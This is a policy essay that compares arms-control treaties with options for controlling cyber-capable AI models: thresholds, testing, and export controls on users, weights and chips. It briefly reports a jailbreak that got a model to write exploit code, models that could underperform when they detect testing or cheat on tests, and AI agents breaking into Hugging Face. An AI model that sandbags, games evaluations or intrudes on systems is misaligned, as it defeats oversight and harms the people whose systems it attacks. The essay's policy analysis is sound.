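Jogalekar thinks the schedules are too static. He cites a 2022 experiment in which software designed more than 40,000 variants of the nerve agent VX, some of them surely unlisted, and he wants lists based on a chemical's biological effects as well as its structure. This is a good argument about monitoring, since nobody has to declare an unlisted chemical unless they make it in bulk. But the ban itself already covers an unlisted variant of VX if somebody makes it to kill people.

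Drafters could adopt, almost unchanged, the schedules' method of listing whole families of chemicals. The entry that covers sarin gives a general formula, and every compound that fits the formula falls under it. An entry for an AI model could likewise cover any model derived from its weights. Inspectors would still struggle to recognise a disguised copy, but its owner could no longer argue that rounding the weights had made it a different model.

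The general purpose criterion is harder to apply to AI. An AI version might forbid anyone to hold a cyber-capable model except for a permitted purpose and on a scale consistent with that purpose. This would bar a ransomware gang from holding a model that the members of Project Glasswing could hold. But the Convention can rely on permitted purposes because its first article bans chemical weapons completely. No treaty bans cyberattacks, and the leading cyber powers carry them out for espionage and in war. An AI agreement would therefore have to name the purposes it forbids. A ban on damaging hospitals or power grids is a plausible start, because in 2015 UN members endorsed a voluntary norm against damaging critical infrastructure.

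Quantity is also a much weaker sign of intent for software, because one copy of the weights is enough for any purpose. The amount of computing the holder devotes to the model and the choice of targets are better signs. A hospital checking its own software has no need to run a thousand copies against other people's networks, but only whoever provides the model or the chips can notice someone doing so.

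### What the Convention does not reach

The OPCW's work on AI concerns tools that help chemists. In March 2026 it published a report on how AI affects the Convention. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes the report's subject as software that models molecules, plans how to synthesise them and predicts their toxicity. Such tools let researchers find a route to a chemical faster and with less expertise, and the OPCW worries that they could also make it easier to design a weapon.

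The report does not set a precedent for limiting AI models. The Convention controls chemicals, the munitions that release them, and equipment specifically designed for using those munitions. A model that suggests a way to make a nerve agent is none of these, although a government that supplied such a model to help somebody build chemical weapons would break the Convention's ban on assistance. Sofi points out that the OPCW cannot require a company to submit its safety test results or to consult the organisation before releasing a model. A model that attacks computers is even further from the OPCW's mandate.

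### Weighted tonnes

The Montreal Protocol controls refrigerants by substance, regardless of how anyone intends to use them. Its annexes list the controlled substances in groups and give each one an ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage that a tonne of it does compared with a tonne of the refrigerant CFC-11. Under UNEP's *Article 3*, the current text of the rule, a party multiplies the tonnes of each substance by its potential and adds up the results within each group, separately for production, imports and exports. Consumption is production plus imports minus exports.

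A hypothetical country makes, imports and exports two halons, which are gases used in fire extinguishers. Halon-1211 has an ozone-depleting potential of 3, and halon-1301 has one of 10. In one year the country makes 100 tonnes of halon-1211, imports 20 and exports 30. It also makes 40 tonnes of halon-1301, imports 10 and exports 20. All the exports go to other parties to the treaty, so the country can deduct them from its consumption. Exports to non-parties have not been deductible since 1993.

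Production: (100 × 3) + (40 × 10) = 700

Imports: (20 × 3) + (10 × 10) = 160

Exports: (30 × 3) + (20 × 10) = 290

Consumption: 700 + 160 − 290 = 570 weighted tonnes

Suppose the country's limit is 500 weighted tonnes. It then has to cut 70, which it can do by giving up either 7 tonnes of halon-1301 or about 23 tonnes of halon-1211, whichever costs less. Officials need figures only from factories and customs posts and don't have to count fire extinguishers.

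This works because two tonnes of a halon do twice as much harm as one, and scientists can compare the harm done by different gases. The test scores of AI models don't add up in this way. A model that solves 60 test tasks is not necessarily twice as dangerous as one that solves 30, and a thousand copies of a model that can't write a browser exploit may still not produce one. Model weights can also cross a border without customs officers seeing them. Computing power is the closest equivalent to tonnes in AI, because officials can count chips and adjust for their speed.

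### Changing the numbers without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol's most useful device for someone drafting an AI agreement is the "adjustment". Under UNEP's *Article 2*, the parties can tighten the limits on substances already listed, or correct an ozone-depleting potential, without ratification by national parliaments. The secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. If the parties try and fail to reach a consensus, they can adopt the proposal by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries with special terms and a majority of the other parties. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

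In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties to the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to bring forward the end of CFC production in developed countries from 2000 to 1996. Adjustments can also be very small. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* includes a change to the ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6.

Adding a new substance to the treaty requires an amendment rather than an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. In October 2016, the parties agreed in Kigali to an amendment controlling HFCs, a family of refrigerants. It entered into force in January 2019, but the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

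A drafter should therefore describe the controlled models in general terms in the treaty and put the numbers in an annex that the parties can adjust. Even then, the two six-month periods mean a change takes about a year from proposal to effect. At the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber tasks that models can handle would double about two and a half times in that year. An AI agreement would need shorter periods, or a technical committee with the power to change numbers between meetings.

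Governments may not accept this kind of majority voting for a technology that their own intelligence services use. The 1987 version of the voting rule, which UNEP also publishes, protected the largest consumers of the controlled substances from being outvoted by requiring the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. An AI agreement could weight votes by computing power in the same way. But the United States hosts most of the world's AI computing power, so it would have a veto, which China would be unlikely to accept.

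### How a control on spyware caught the defenders

Governments have already tried to define dangerous software. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 states to coordinate their export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. After it emerged that repressive governments were using surveillance software from European companies, France and the United Kingdom persuaded the other members to add "intrusion software" to the controls in 2013.

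The members defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections, and then takes data or makes a program follow outside instructions. They tried to keep the control narrow by covering the tools that generate, install or operate intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. The Stimson Center's *Reimagining Cyber Arms Control* explains that they wanted to reach the producers without catching people who had spyware on their devices.

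The definition fits spyware, but also the exploits that security researchers write to prove a flaw is real. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, use tools that generate such exploits. The control also covered technical knowledge for developing intrusion software. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might therefore have needed an export licence to explain it to the company.

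Security companies and researchers noticed the problem in 2015, when the US government began to write the control into its rules. According to the Stimson Center, the government also indicated that it might use the control to regulate trade in zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Human rights groups joined technology companies in objecting, even though the control was meant to protect the activists and journalists those groups defend. The Wassenaar members added exemptions in 2016 and 2017 for people disclosing a flaw or responding to an attack.

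These exemptions depend on the exporter's purpose. The same exploit needs no licence when a researcher sends it to the company that can fix the flaw, but may need one when a spyware firm sells it. In effect, the members added a small general purpose criterion four years after writing the control. The Stimson Center attributes part of the trouble to governments consulting too few technical experts.

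Such a mistake might be harder to correct today. Wassenaar members decide everything by consensus, and the US government has accused Russia of blocking new controls since 2022. The Montreal Protocol avoids this problem by using a majority vote.

A careless definition of a dangerous AI model would do more damage than the 2013 control. For example, the definition "a model that can produce working exploits" would cover the model Mozilla used when it fixed 423 flaws in a month.

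### Three ways to define a controlled model

A compute threshold covers any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report to the government on models above 10²⁶ operations, or 100 trillion trillion. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵, a tenth as many. A compute threshold is the only definition that identifies a controlled model before it exists, because a developer can estimate the number of operations before training begins. A regulator can compare that figure with the chips and electricity that the developer used.

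Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, object that Biden's order was justified by the harm AI might do, including cyberattacks, but set its threshold by what goes into training. They argue that a small system trained on specialised data can be dangerous too, and point to Ukraine's army, which uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models. They also think a purely numerical threshold is easy to bargain away. The US government issued a compute-based rule on exports of chips and model weights in January 2025. Within four months it announced it would rescind the rule, citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy.

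Gupta and Reddie's military examples are mostly about recognising targets, which is a much narrower task than breaking into computers. The strongest cyber models so far have been large general ones, and Anthropic's staff say that Mythos Preview's ability came with general improvements. Compute is therefore a better guide to cyber ability than they suggest, at least for the first models to reach a given level, but it is a poor guide for the models that follow. By Epoch AI's estimates, the European threshold covers GPT-5 but not Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, and the American threshold covers neither.

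A capability threshold controls any model that can do certain things in a test. OpenAI set one for its own models in its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a goal.

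According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model. Seven months earlier, it had treated a model as "High", the level below, for the first time. OpenAI still sold Astra after the designation. Two days later it began giving selected organisations access, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. An agreement could likewise use a capability threshold to trigger safeguards without banning the model altogether.

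Words such as "many" and "well-defended" leave much to the tester's judgement. This matters more when two rival governments are arguing over a model than when a company is applying its own rules. OpenAI's August statement also raises the question of who has the burden of proof. If a developer has to show that its model is below the threshold, testers will have to run expensive trials on a great many models. But a developer gains by testing as little as possible if the parties have to show that its model is above the threshold.

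The third option is to ban certain uses without restricting the models. The Stimson Center favours rules about behaviour and outcomes for cyber tools in general, because such rules don't go out of date when the technology changes. A ban on attacking hospitals, for example, applies whether the attacker uses a large model, a small model or no model.

Gupta and Reddie combine the last two approaches. They would treat an AI system as weaponised, whatever its developer intended, if somebody intentionally uses it to cause harm or if it has an immediate capability to do so, such as generating zero-day exploits. The capability test repeats the mistake of 2013. It would classify a model that Mozilla uses only to repair its own browser as weaponised, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention does not treat a toxic chemical with a permitted purpose as a weapon.

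### One small model under each definition

Consider an invented model called Lockpick. A small company trains it with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text and code. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for every token, so the sum is:

6 × (20 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations

The company then lets Lockpick practise writing exploits, which takes another 0.3 × 10²⁴, for a total of 1.5 × 10²⁴. The weights take up 20 gigabytes in an eight-bit format and fit on an expensive gaming graphics card. Lockpick builds a working exploit half the time when given the patch for a browser flaw. It is bad at long tasks and gets stuck after a few steps in a simulated corporate network.

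The American and European compute thresholds would not cover Lockpick. Its training took 1.5 per cent of the operations in the American threshold and 15 per cent of those in the European one. The parties could lower the threshold to 10²⁴ operations, but it would then also cover Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022 that could not do what Lockpick does. Biden's order set a lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and an agreement could set a similar one for cyber data. But exploit practice made up only a fifth of Lockpick's training, so a threshold for models trained "mainly" on cyber data would not cover it either. The ordinary threshold would, however, cover a huge model built to generate films.

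Whether a capability threshold covers Lockpick depends on the test. Lockpick would fall short of OpenAI's Critical level, because it works from published patches and can't carry out a whole attack, but it would meet a threshold based on exploit writing alone. The choice of test would also matter for real models such as GLM-5.3, which seems to be better at browser exploits than at cyber tasks in general.

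An attacker could also combine models, using a larger general model to plan the attack and explore the network, and Lockpick to supply exploits as needed. Each model might pass its own test, and nobody would have tested the two together. A model also can't be tested until its weights exist and somebody knows about them, and a small company that has never heard of the agreement won't send Lockpick to a laboratory.

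A ban on harmful uses rightly allows a browser maker to check its patches with Lockpick and forbids a gang from attacking a hospital with it. But the company can still legally publish the model's weights. After that, enforcing the ban depends on identifying each attacker, usually after the damage is done and often in another country.

None of the three is sufficient alone, but they fail in different ways, so a drafter can combine them much as the Chemical Weapons Convention combines its criterion with its schedules. The ban on harmful uses would apply to every model. A list would name the models that need special safeguards, and tests would decide which models go on it. Compute would determine only which developers must submit a model for testing. Lockpick would still go untested at first, so the parties would also need the power to require testing of a smaller model when they had evidence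 of what it could do. That evidence might not be hard to find, because small companies tend to publish their best test results.

### Who would test the models

Developers currently do much of the testing themselves. They know their models best and can test them with the safeguards switched off, but they also decide what the results mean. Sofi notes that Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before a model crossed a capability threshold. It dropped the promise in February 2026, arguing that such commitments don't work if competitors fail to match them. An agreement that relied on each company's own thresholds would change whenever a company rewrote its policy.

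Government institutes are the obvious alternative. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together, although neither had any authority over the Chinese company that made it. But China is unlikely to let two Western institutes decide whether a Chinese model belongs on a restricted list, and the United States would not give a Chinese institute that power over American companies.

The OPCW sends each sample from an investigation to at least two of the national laboratories in its network, which have to pass regular proficiency tests. Under a similar arrangement for AI, an American, a Chinese and a third institute could run the same tests on the same model. They would have to use the same tools and budget, because a model could stay below the agreement's threshold with a small budget and cross it with a larger one.

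But testing a model is harder than testing a chemical. A laboratory can identify sarin by its structure, but a developer could train a model to do badly when it detects a test. Models can also cheat, as AISI found. Publishing the tests would let developers train for them, while keeping them secret would invite accusations of bias. The best realistic tests also use actual, unpatched flaws, so an institute that shared them with its counterpart in a rival country would give that country the means to attack its own country's computers.

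### How soon a number goes out of date

A compute threshold misses more models as time passes. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. If that trend continued, matching a model that took 100 trillion trillion operations to train when governments signed a treaty would take about 26 trillion trillion after fifteen and a half months, the time the Montreal Protocol needed to enter into force. After just over four years, the time the Chemical Weapons Convention needed, it would take little more than 1 trillion trillion, less than Lockpick took.

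The estimate is very uncertain. Its range for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, and it is based on how well models predict text, which may not improve at the same rate as hacking ability. But even at the slowest rate in that range, the required computation would fall to about a thirteenth of its starting level over the Convention's four years.

A capability threshold has the opposite fault because it covers more models every year. Suppose an agreement had restricted any model able to finish AISI's 32-step network attack at least once in ten attempts. In April 2026 it would have covered only Mythos Preview. By July it would have covered at least six models, including four closed models on public sale. The restriction would have had little effect on Kimi K3 after Moonshot published its weights.

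Some of these models may also become less dangerous as defenders fix the flaws the models can find. If entries were never removed, the list would eventually restrict tools that every programmer uses. The parties could let each entry expire after a year unless they vote to renew it, so those who want to keep a restriction would have to win the vote.

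## Choosing where the control applies: users, weights or chips

A definition settles which models an agreement covers, but someone still has to control them. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments control the companies that make and trade the gases. The Chemical Weapons Convention applies controls at several points. For example, companies declare what they make, and before a party allows the transfer of a Schedule 3 chemical to a state outside the treaty, it must get a certificate from that state's government. In the certificate, the government names the final users and promises that they will use the chemical only for permitted purposes.

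A state can apply controls to an AI model's users, its weights, or the chips that train and run it. Each choice puts the duty on different companies and leaves different gaps.

| Point of control | Who must obey | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Companies that run closed models as a service | Use of those models by people who fail the vetting | Open-weight models, tricks that defeat the safeguards, borrowed accounts |
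| Weights | Whoever holds an unpublished file | Transfer of the file abroad, and publication if the rule extends to it | Files already public, theft, developers in other countries |
| Chips | Chip makers, exporters and cloud companies | Very large training runs and attacks on a mass scale | Single servers, smuggled or rented chips, cheaper training methods |

### Vetting the users of a closed model

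A company that keeps its weights private can choose its users, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-5.6 in June 2026 after the White House asked it to limit the model to a small number of government-approved partners, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI said it did not believe that such a process "should become the long-term default". In September it again started with selected organisations when it released GPT-6 Astra.

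Anthropic's launch of 9 June shows how vetting works inside a service. The company released the same underlying model as two products, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted defenders, called Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the products differ in their safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each exchange with Fable 5. When they detect a potentially harmful cyber task, they block the request, and an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Mythos 5 has fewer of these safeguards.

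The filters have to guess a user's purpose from the request, so Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. It also concedes that nobody can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model's safeguards fail. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to find successful attempts and shut them down. Vetting can fail too, because an attacker can buy or steal an approved user's account. But it is the only one of these controls that considers what people want the model for, so it is the closest to the Chemical Weapons Convention's general purpose criterion.

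### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after the launch, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. His central demand, quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, was that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. That term covers people in the United States who are neither citizens nor lawful residents, and Anthropic understood the order to include its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

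Anthropic received the US government's letter at 5.21 in the afternoon, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

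The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later repeated the exercise on other models and reported that weaker ones, including GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the order cut off only one source of an ability that people could get elsewhere, including from a Chinese company that Lutnick had no power over.

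The government's case is harder to judge because officials published little of it. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic says it received no specific details and only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that an unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

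Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release. A foreign government would have reason to wonder whether the order was a punishment, though none of this proves that it was.

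The department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 18 days offline. In July, however, only approved US institutions could use Mythos 5, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

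In return, the government got a new classifier, which, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Treaty drafters should not copy the order's nationality test for who may use a model, which would have let an American criminal use Fable 5 and kept out a British hospital. Nationality makes even less sense in an agreement among many states, since each party's citizens are foreigners to all the others. The certificate for Schedule 3 chemicals is a better starting point because it states who will use the chemical and for what.

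The order also did not address models that people can download. The next day, Lawfare notes, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that no government could switch off.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Just Security points out that the department had regularly sent such "is informed" letters to companies exporting chips and chip-making equipment to China, but had never sent one about an AI model.

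The difficulty is that Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers, not the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of software as an export. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

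The government's best answer is that if a foreign company can train its own model on Fable's replies, a process called distillation, then enough replies amount to a partial transfer of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing and compares it with ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. With a lot of work, an expert can reconstruct something like the source code from the object code. Yet the department's rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the mere possibility of distillation should not make access to a model an export.

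Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, suggests in Lawfare that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed for a cyberattack tool. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular outputs.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question in that case. Four members of Congress, two from each party, had already asked Lutnick in a letter whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global,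 2026).

A treaty can easily avoid the American legal problem by distinguishing between handing over a model's weights and letting somebody use the model, and stating which of them it restricts. If it covered only "exports" or "transfers", each party would decide for itself whether a hosted service counted, and parties with large AI companies would probably decide that it didn't.

### Keeping the weights at home

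The United States tried to control weights before it tried to control users. The compute-based export rule of January 2025 created a control number, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company would generally need a licence to send such weights abroad. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts this threshold at roughly twice the training compute of the most advanced models of the time, so at first the rule would have covered few models or none.

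The rule exempted all published weights. American export law counts a technology as published once the public can get it and freely pass it on, and Harvard Law Review links such exceptions to the constitutional protection of free speech. This had the odd result that a company could need a licence to copy a file to one overseas data centre, but not to put the same file on the internet.

*The Open Weight Paradox* describes the rule as largely symbolic, partly because of this exemption. That seems a little harsh, because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had no intention of publishing their best models, and a licence requirement would have limited the number of countries where a spy could look for their weights. But the rule did not bind thieves or foreign developers, and it gave American developers who wanted to avoid the paperwork a reason to publish.

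The Trump administration announced the rule's withdrawal that May, before its effects could be seen. Harvard Law Review treats the rule as gone, while Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, when officials became worried about Fable and Mythos a year later, they had no working category for AI models and used a letter instead.

China may adopt its own control on weights. Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, describes draft rules that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The draft's thresholds for large models are 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. The commerce ministry says foreigners could still use certain Chinese AI services through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The public consultation runs until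 15 November 2026.

The Chinese draft is nearly the opposite of the American order. Lutnick stopped foreigners from using a service that never gave them the weights, whereas the Chinese ministries would restrict the weights and leave the services open. The Chinese choice makes more sense for limiting the spread of a dangerous model, because a company can't take back weights it has released, as it could with access to a service.

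The leaderboard criterion, which covers only the ten best models, keeps pace with the technology, unlike a fixed number of operations. But a model would stop being controlled as soon as ten better ones existed, however much harm it could still do, and the parties to a treaty would have to agree on who runs the leaderboard. The limit on parameters is the easiest to avoid, since a developer can train a smaller model for longer.

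If meeting any one of these thresholds is enough, the rules would cover a model like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). They would come too late for Kimi K3 itself because its weights are already public. The day after Kimi K3's release, Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open-source AI, though he also warned about the pace of the technology. Within weeks, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*, China's commerce ministry was reportedly discussing tighter export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai).

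China may care more about keeping its technology from competitors than about preventing cyberattacks. For a negotiator, that motive matters less than the fact that both governments have now considered restricting the export of weights. An agreement to coordinate such controls would be a smaller step than one to create them.

### Open weights after publication

American officials have also considered restricting Chinese open models inside the United States. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the question of whether such a ban would apply to an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative on a server in Europe. The think tank wants prosecutors to pursue harmful conduct rather than the code. A ban would mostly affect companies that obey the law, since criminals who have already downloaded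 a model have no reason to delete it.

Export licences for open models would require the developer to check who each recipient was, and the models would then no longer be open, as Just Security points out. Licences would also do little about misuse by people in the developer's own country.

These objections apply mainly to controls on the file. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints.

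Many people who want to run a large open model will rent chips from a cloud company. A state could require cloud companies to vet customers who run a listed model at scale, much as Anthropic vets users of Mythos 5. This would hamper a small criminal group without its own hardware, but not an intelligence service with its own data centre. It would also stop working for any model that became small enough to run on a home computer. Websites that host model files could remove listed models, but people would keep sharing copies elsewhere.

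For the weights themselves, then, the last good opportunity comes before publication.

### Testing before release

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", set up a process for this stage. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes it as federal screening of selected models for up to 30 days before release. Developers take part voluntarily, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026). Federal agencies had until August to create a formal way of assessing models' cyber capabilities.

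Some officials had wanted much stricter rules. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, proposed a system like the one for new medicines, in which a developer would have to prove a model safe before selling it. Pushback from people close to Silicon Valley led to the voluntary version. Ten days after signing the order, the administration imposed the licence requirement on Anthropic. This showed companies what might happen if they declined to cooperate, although Anthropic had cooperated and still lost access to its own product.

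Leicht and Phillips-Robins, both at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, worry that after this, a company that finds a dangerous ability in its next model may keep quiet rather than risk a ban, if no law requires it to tell anyone. The same problem would arise between states. If a party reported a dangerous model in good faith and the others then used the report against its companies, it would not report the next one. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

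Tests of open-weight models have to be stricter than tests of closed ones, where testers can give the developer credit for filters and monitoring. Testers have to assume that users will remove an open model's safeguards, so they must judge it by the most harmful thing it can do without them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that the bar for releasing such a model could become prohibitively high. They want CAISI to develop tests for open models now, so that officials have some option besides a ban when a worrying one appears. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* takes a similar position. It calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

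Tests before release also miss what happens inside the company before then. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July included an experimental model that OpenAI was still evaluating. It had no outside users to vet, and nobody had published or exported its weights. An agreement that applied only at release would not have covered it. Drafters could address this by having some duties start when training ends, such as securing the weights and isolating the test systems.

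### Chips as the precursor chemicals of AI

Chips are AI's closest equivalent to the precursors of a nerve agent. A handful of companies design the most advanced AI chips, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. The refrigerant industry of 1987 was also concentrated, so governments could limit the supply by dealing with a small number of companies.

The history of chemical precursors gives some grounds for optimism. In the 1980s Iraq bought much of what it needed to make chemical weapons from Western traders. A Dutch businessman, Frans van Anraat, supplied more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, which Iraq used to make mustard gas. Western governments began coordinating their export controls on precursors in 1985 through an informal body called the Australia Group, and the Chemical Weapons Convention later put thiodiglycol on Schedule 2. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted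 van Anraat of complicity in war crimes.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the restrictions have left Chinese companies with less computing power. But smugglers have weakened the controls, and DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models by using its chips more efficiently. Just Security sees more value in controls on the machines that make chips, where they still impose real costs and delays. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify that their chips stay in authorised places.

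A company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet without importing them. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The same gap made the Fable order legally doubtful, and the Remote Access Security Act would close it for chips as well as models. An international agreement would need a similar clause, or non-member states could train models in member states' data centres.

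An order for AI chips is much weaker evidence of the buyer's purpose than an order for a chemical weapons precursor. Thiodiglycol, which can be made into mustard gas, has a few ordinary uses, such as in inks and dyeing, so a country with a small textile industry has no good reason to order a thousand tonnes. Someone who orders a thousand AI chips may want to forecast the weather, design medicines, make films or write exploits, and can switch from one to another in an afternoon. Chips also keep working for years, whereas a factory making mustard gas has to keep buying thiodiglycol, and each purchase is another chance to catch it.

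A limit on chips therefore can't distinguish dangerous work from harmless work. It can only distinguish large projects from small ones. Nvidia's H200 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 per cent of that. To train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, a developer would need:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

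2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips

A register of every site with more than 10,000 such chips would include this project's site and few others. Lockpick, the hypothetical small model that turns browser patches into exploits, took 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so its developer could train it in the same time on about 480 chips. Lowering the threshold to 400 chips would add Lockpick's training site, along with many universities, banks and film studios. Lockpick runs on a single graphics card, and no government could keep a useful register of graphics cards.

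Chip controls are most useful for finding out who might be training the next leading model. They give states a list of the developers whose work needs testing, much as declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention give inspectors a list of plants. They are much less useful for controlling a model that already exists.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins point out that a government can't get chips back once they have left the country, just as it can't take back open weights once they are released. They suggest barring large sales to places where Chinese developers are likely to be the real users, especially in Southeast Asia, or capping total exports to countries that are not allies. Either measure would help the United States keep its lead, but would be a weak basis for a treaty with China, because China would be agreeing to its own exclusion.

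### Who loses when access is restricted

The Stimson Center's essay, published on 29 June while Fable 5 was still offline, argues against relying on any restrictions. Vetting and export controls let a few companies and American agencies decide who gets the best tools. Officials can also use a safety rule to punish a company that has displeased them, and Anthropic's dispute with the military makes that a reasonable suspicion. Companies can abuse such power too. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it sent requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model without telling the user. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later, after researchers objected.

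The think tank is also concerned about countries other than the few that produce AI. Closed models often cost more and are harder to adapt to local needs, so many poorer countries have turned to open ones. The June order gave them another reason to do so. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that a country able to "turn off the switch" overnight would damage its own AI companies as well as the economies that depend on them. The list that Lutnick approved on 26 June restored Mythos 5 to American organisations that run critical infrastructure, while a power company in Kenya or a hospital in Peru faces the same attackers with a weaker model and fewer staff.

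People can benefit from a restricted model without using it. When Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix hundreds of flaws in Firefox, everyone who updated the browser got the fixes, whatever country they were in. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think the defenders of important software may have needed only a few weeks' lead. A mistaken restriction is also easier to undo than a mistaken release. The order against Fable 5, for example, lasted only 18 days.

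Vetted access for large American companies works well for widely used software but badly for everything else. No Glasswing member is going to check the billing system that a local firm wrote for one Peruvian hospital. The hospital's own staff or contractors would have to do it, and they need a capable model for the job. If they are excluded from vetted access, they can use only models they can download. An agreement could require companies to open their programmes to qualified defenders in every party's territory, which might also help persuade states to join.

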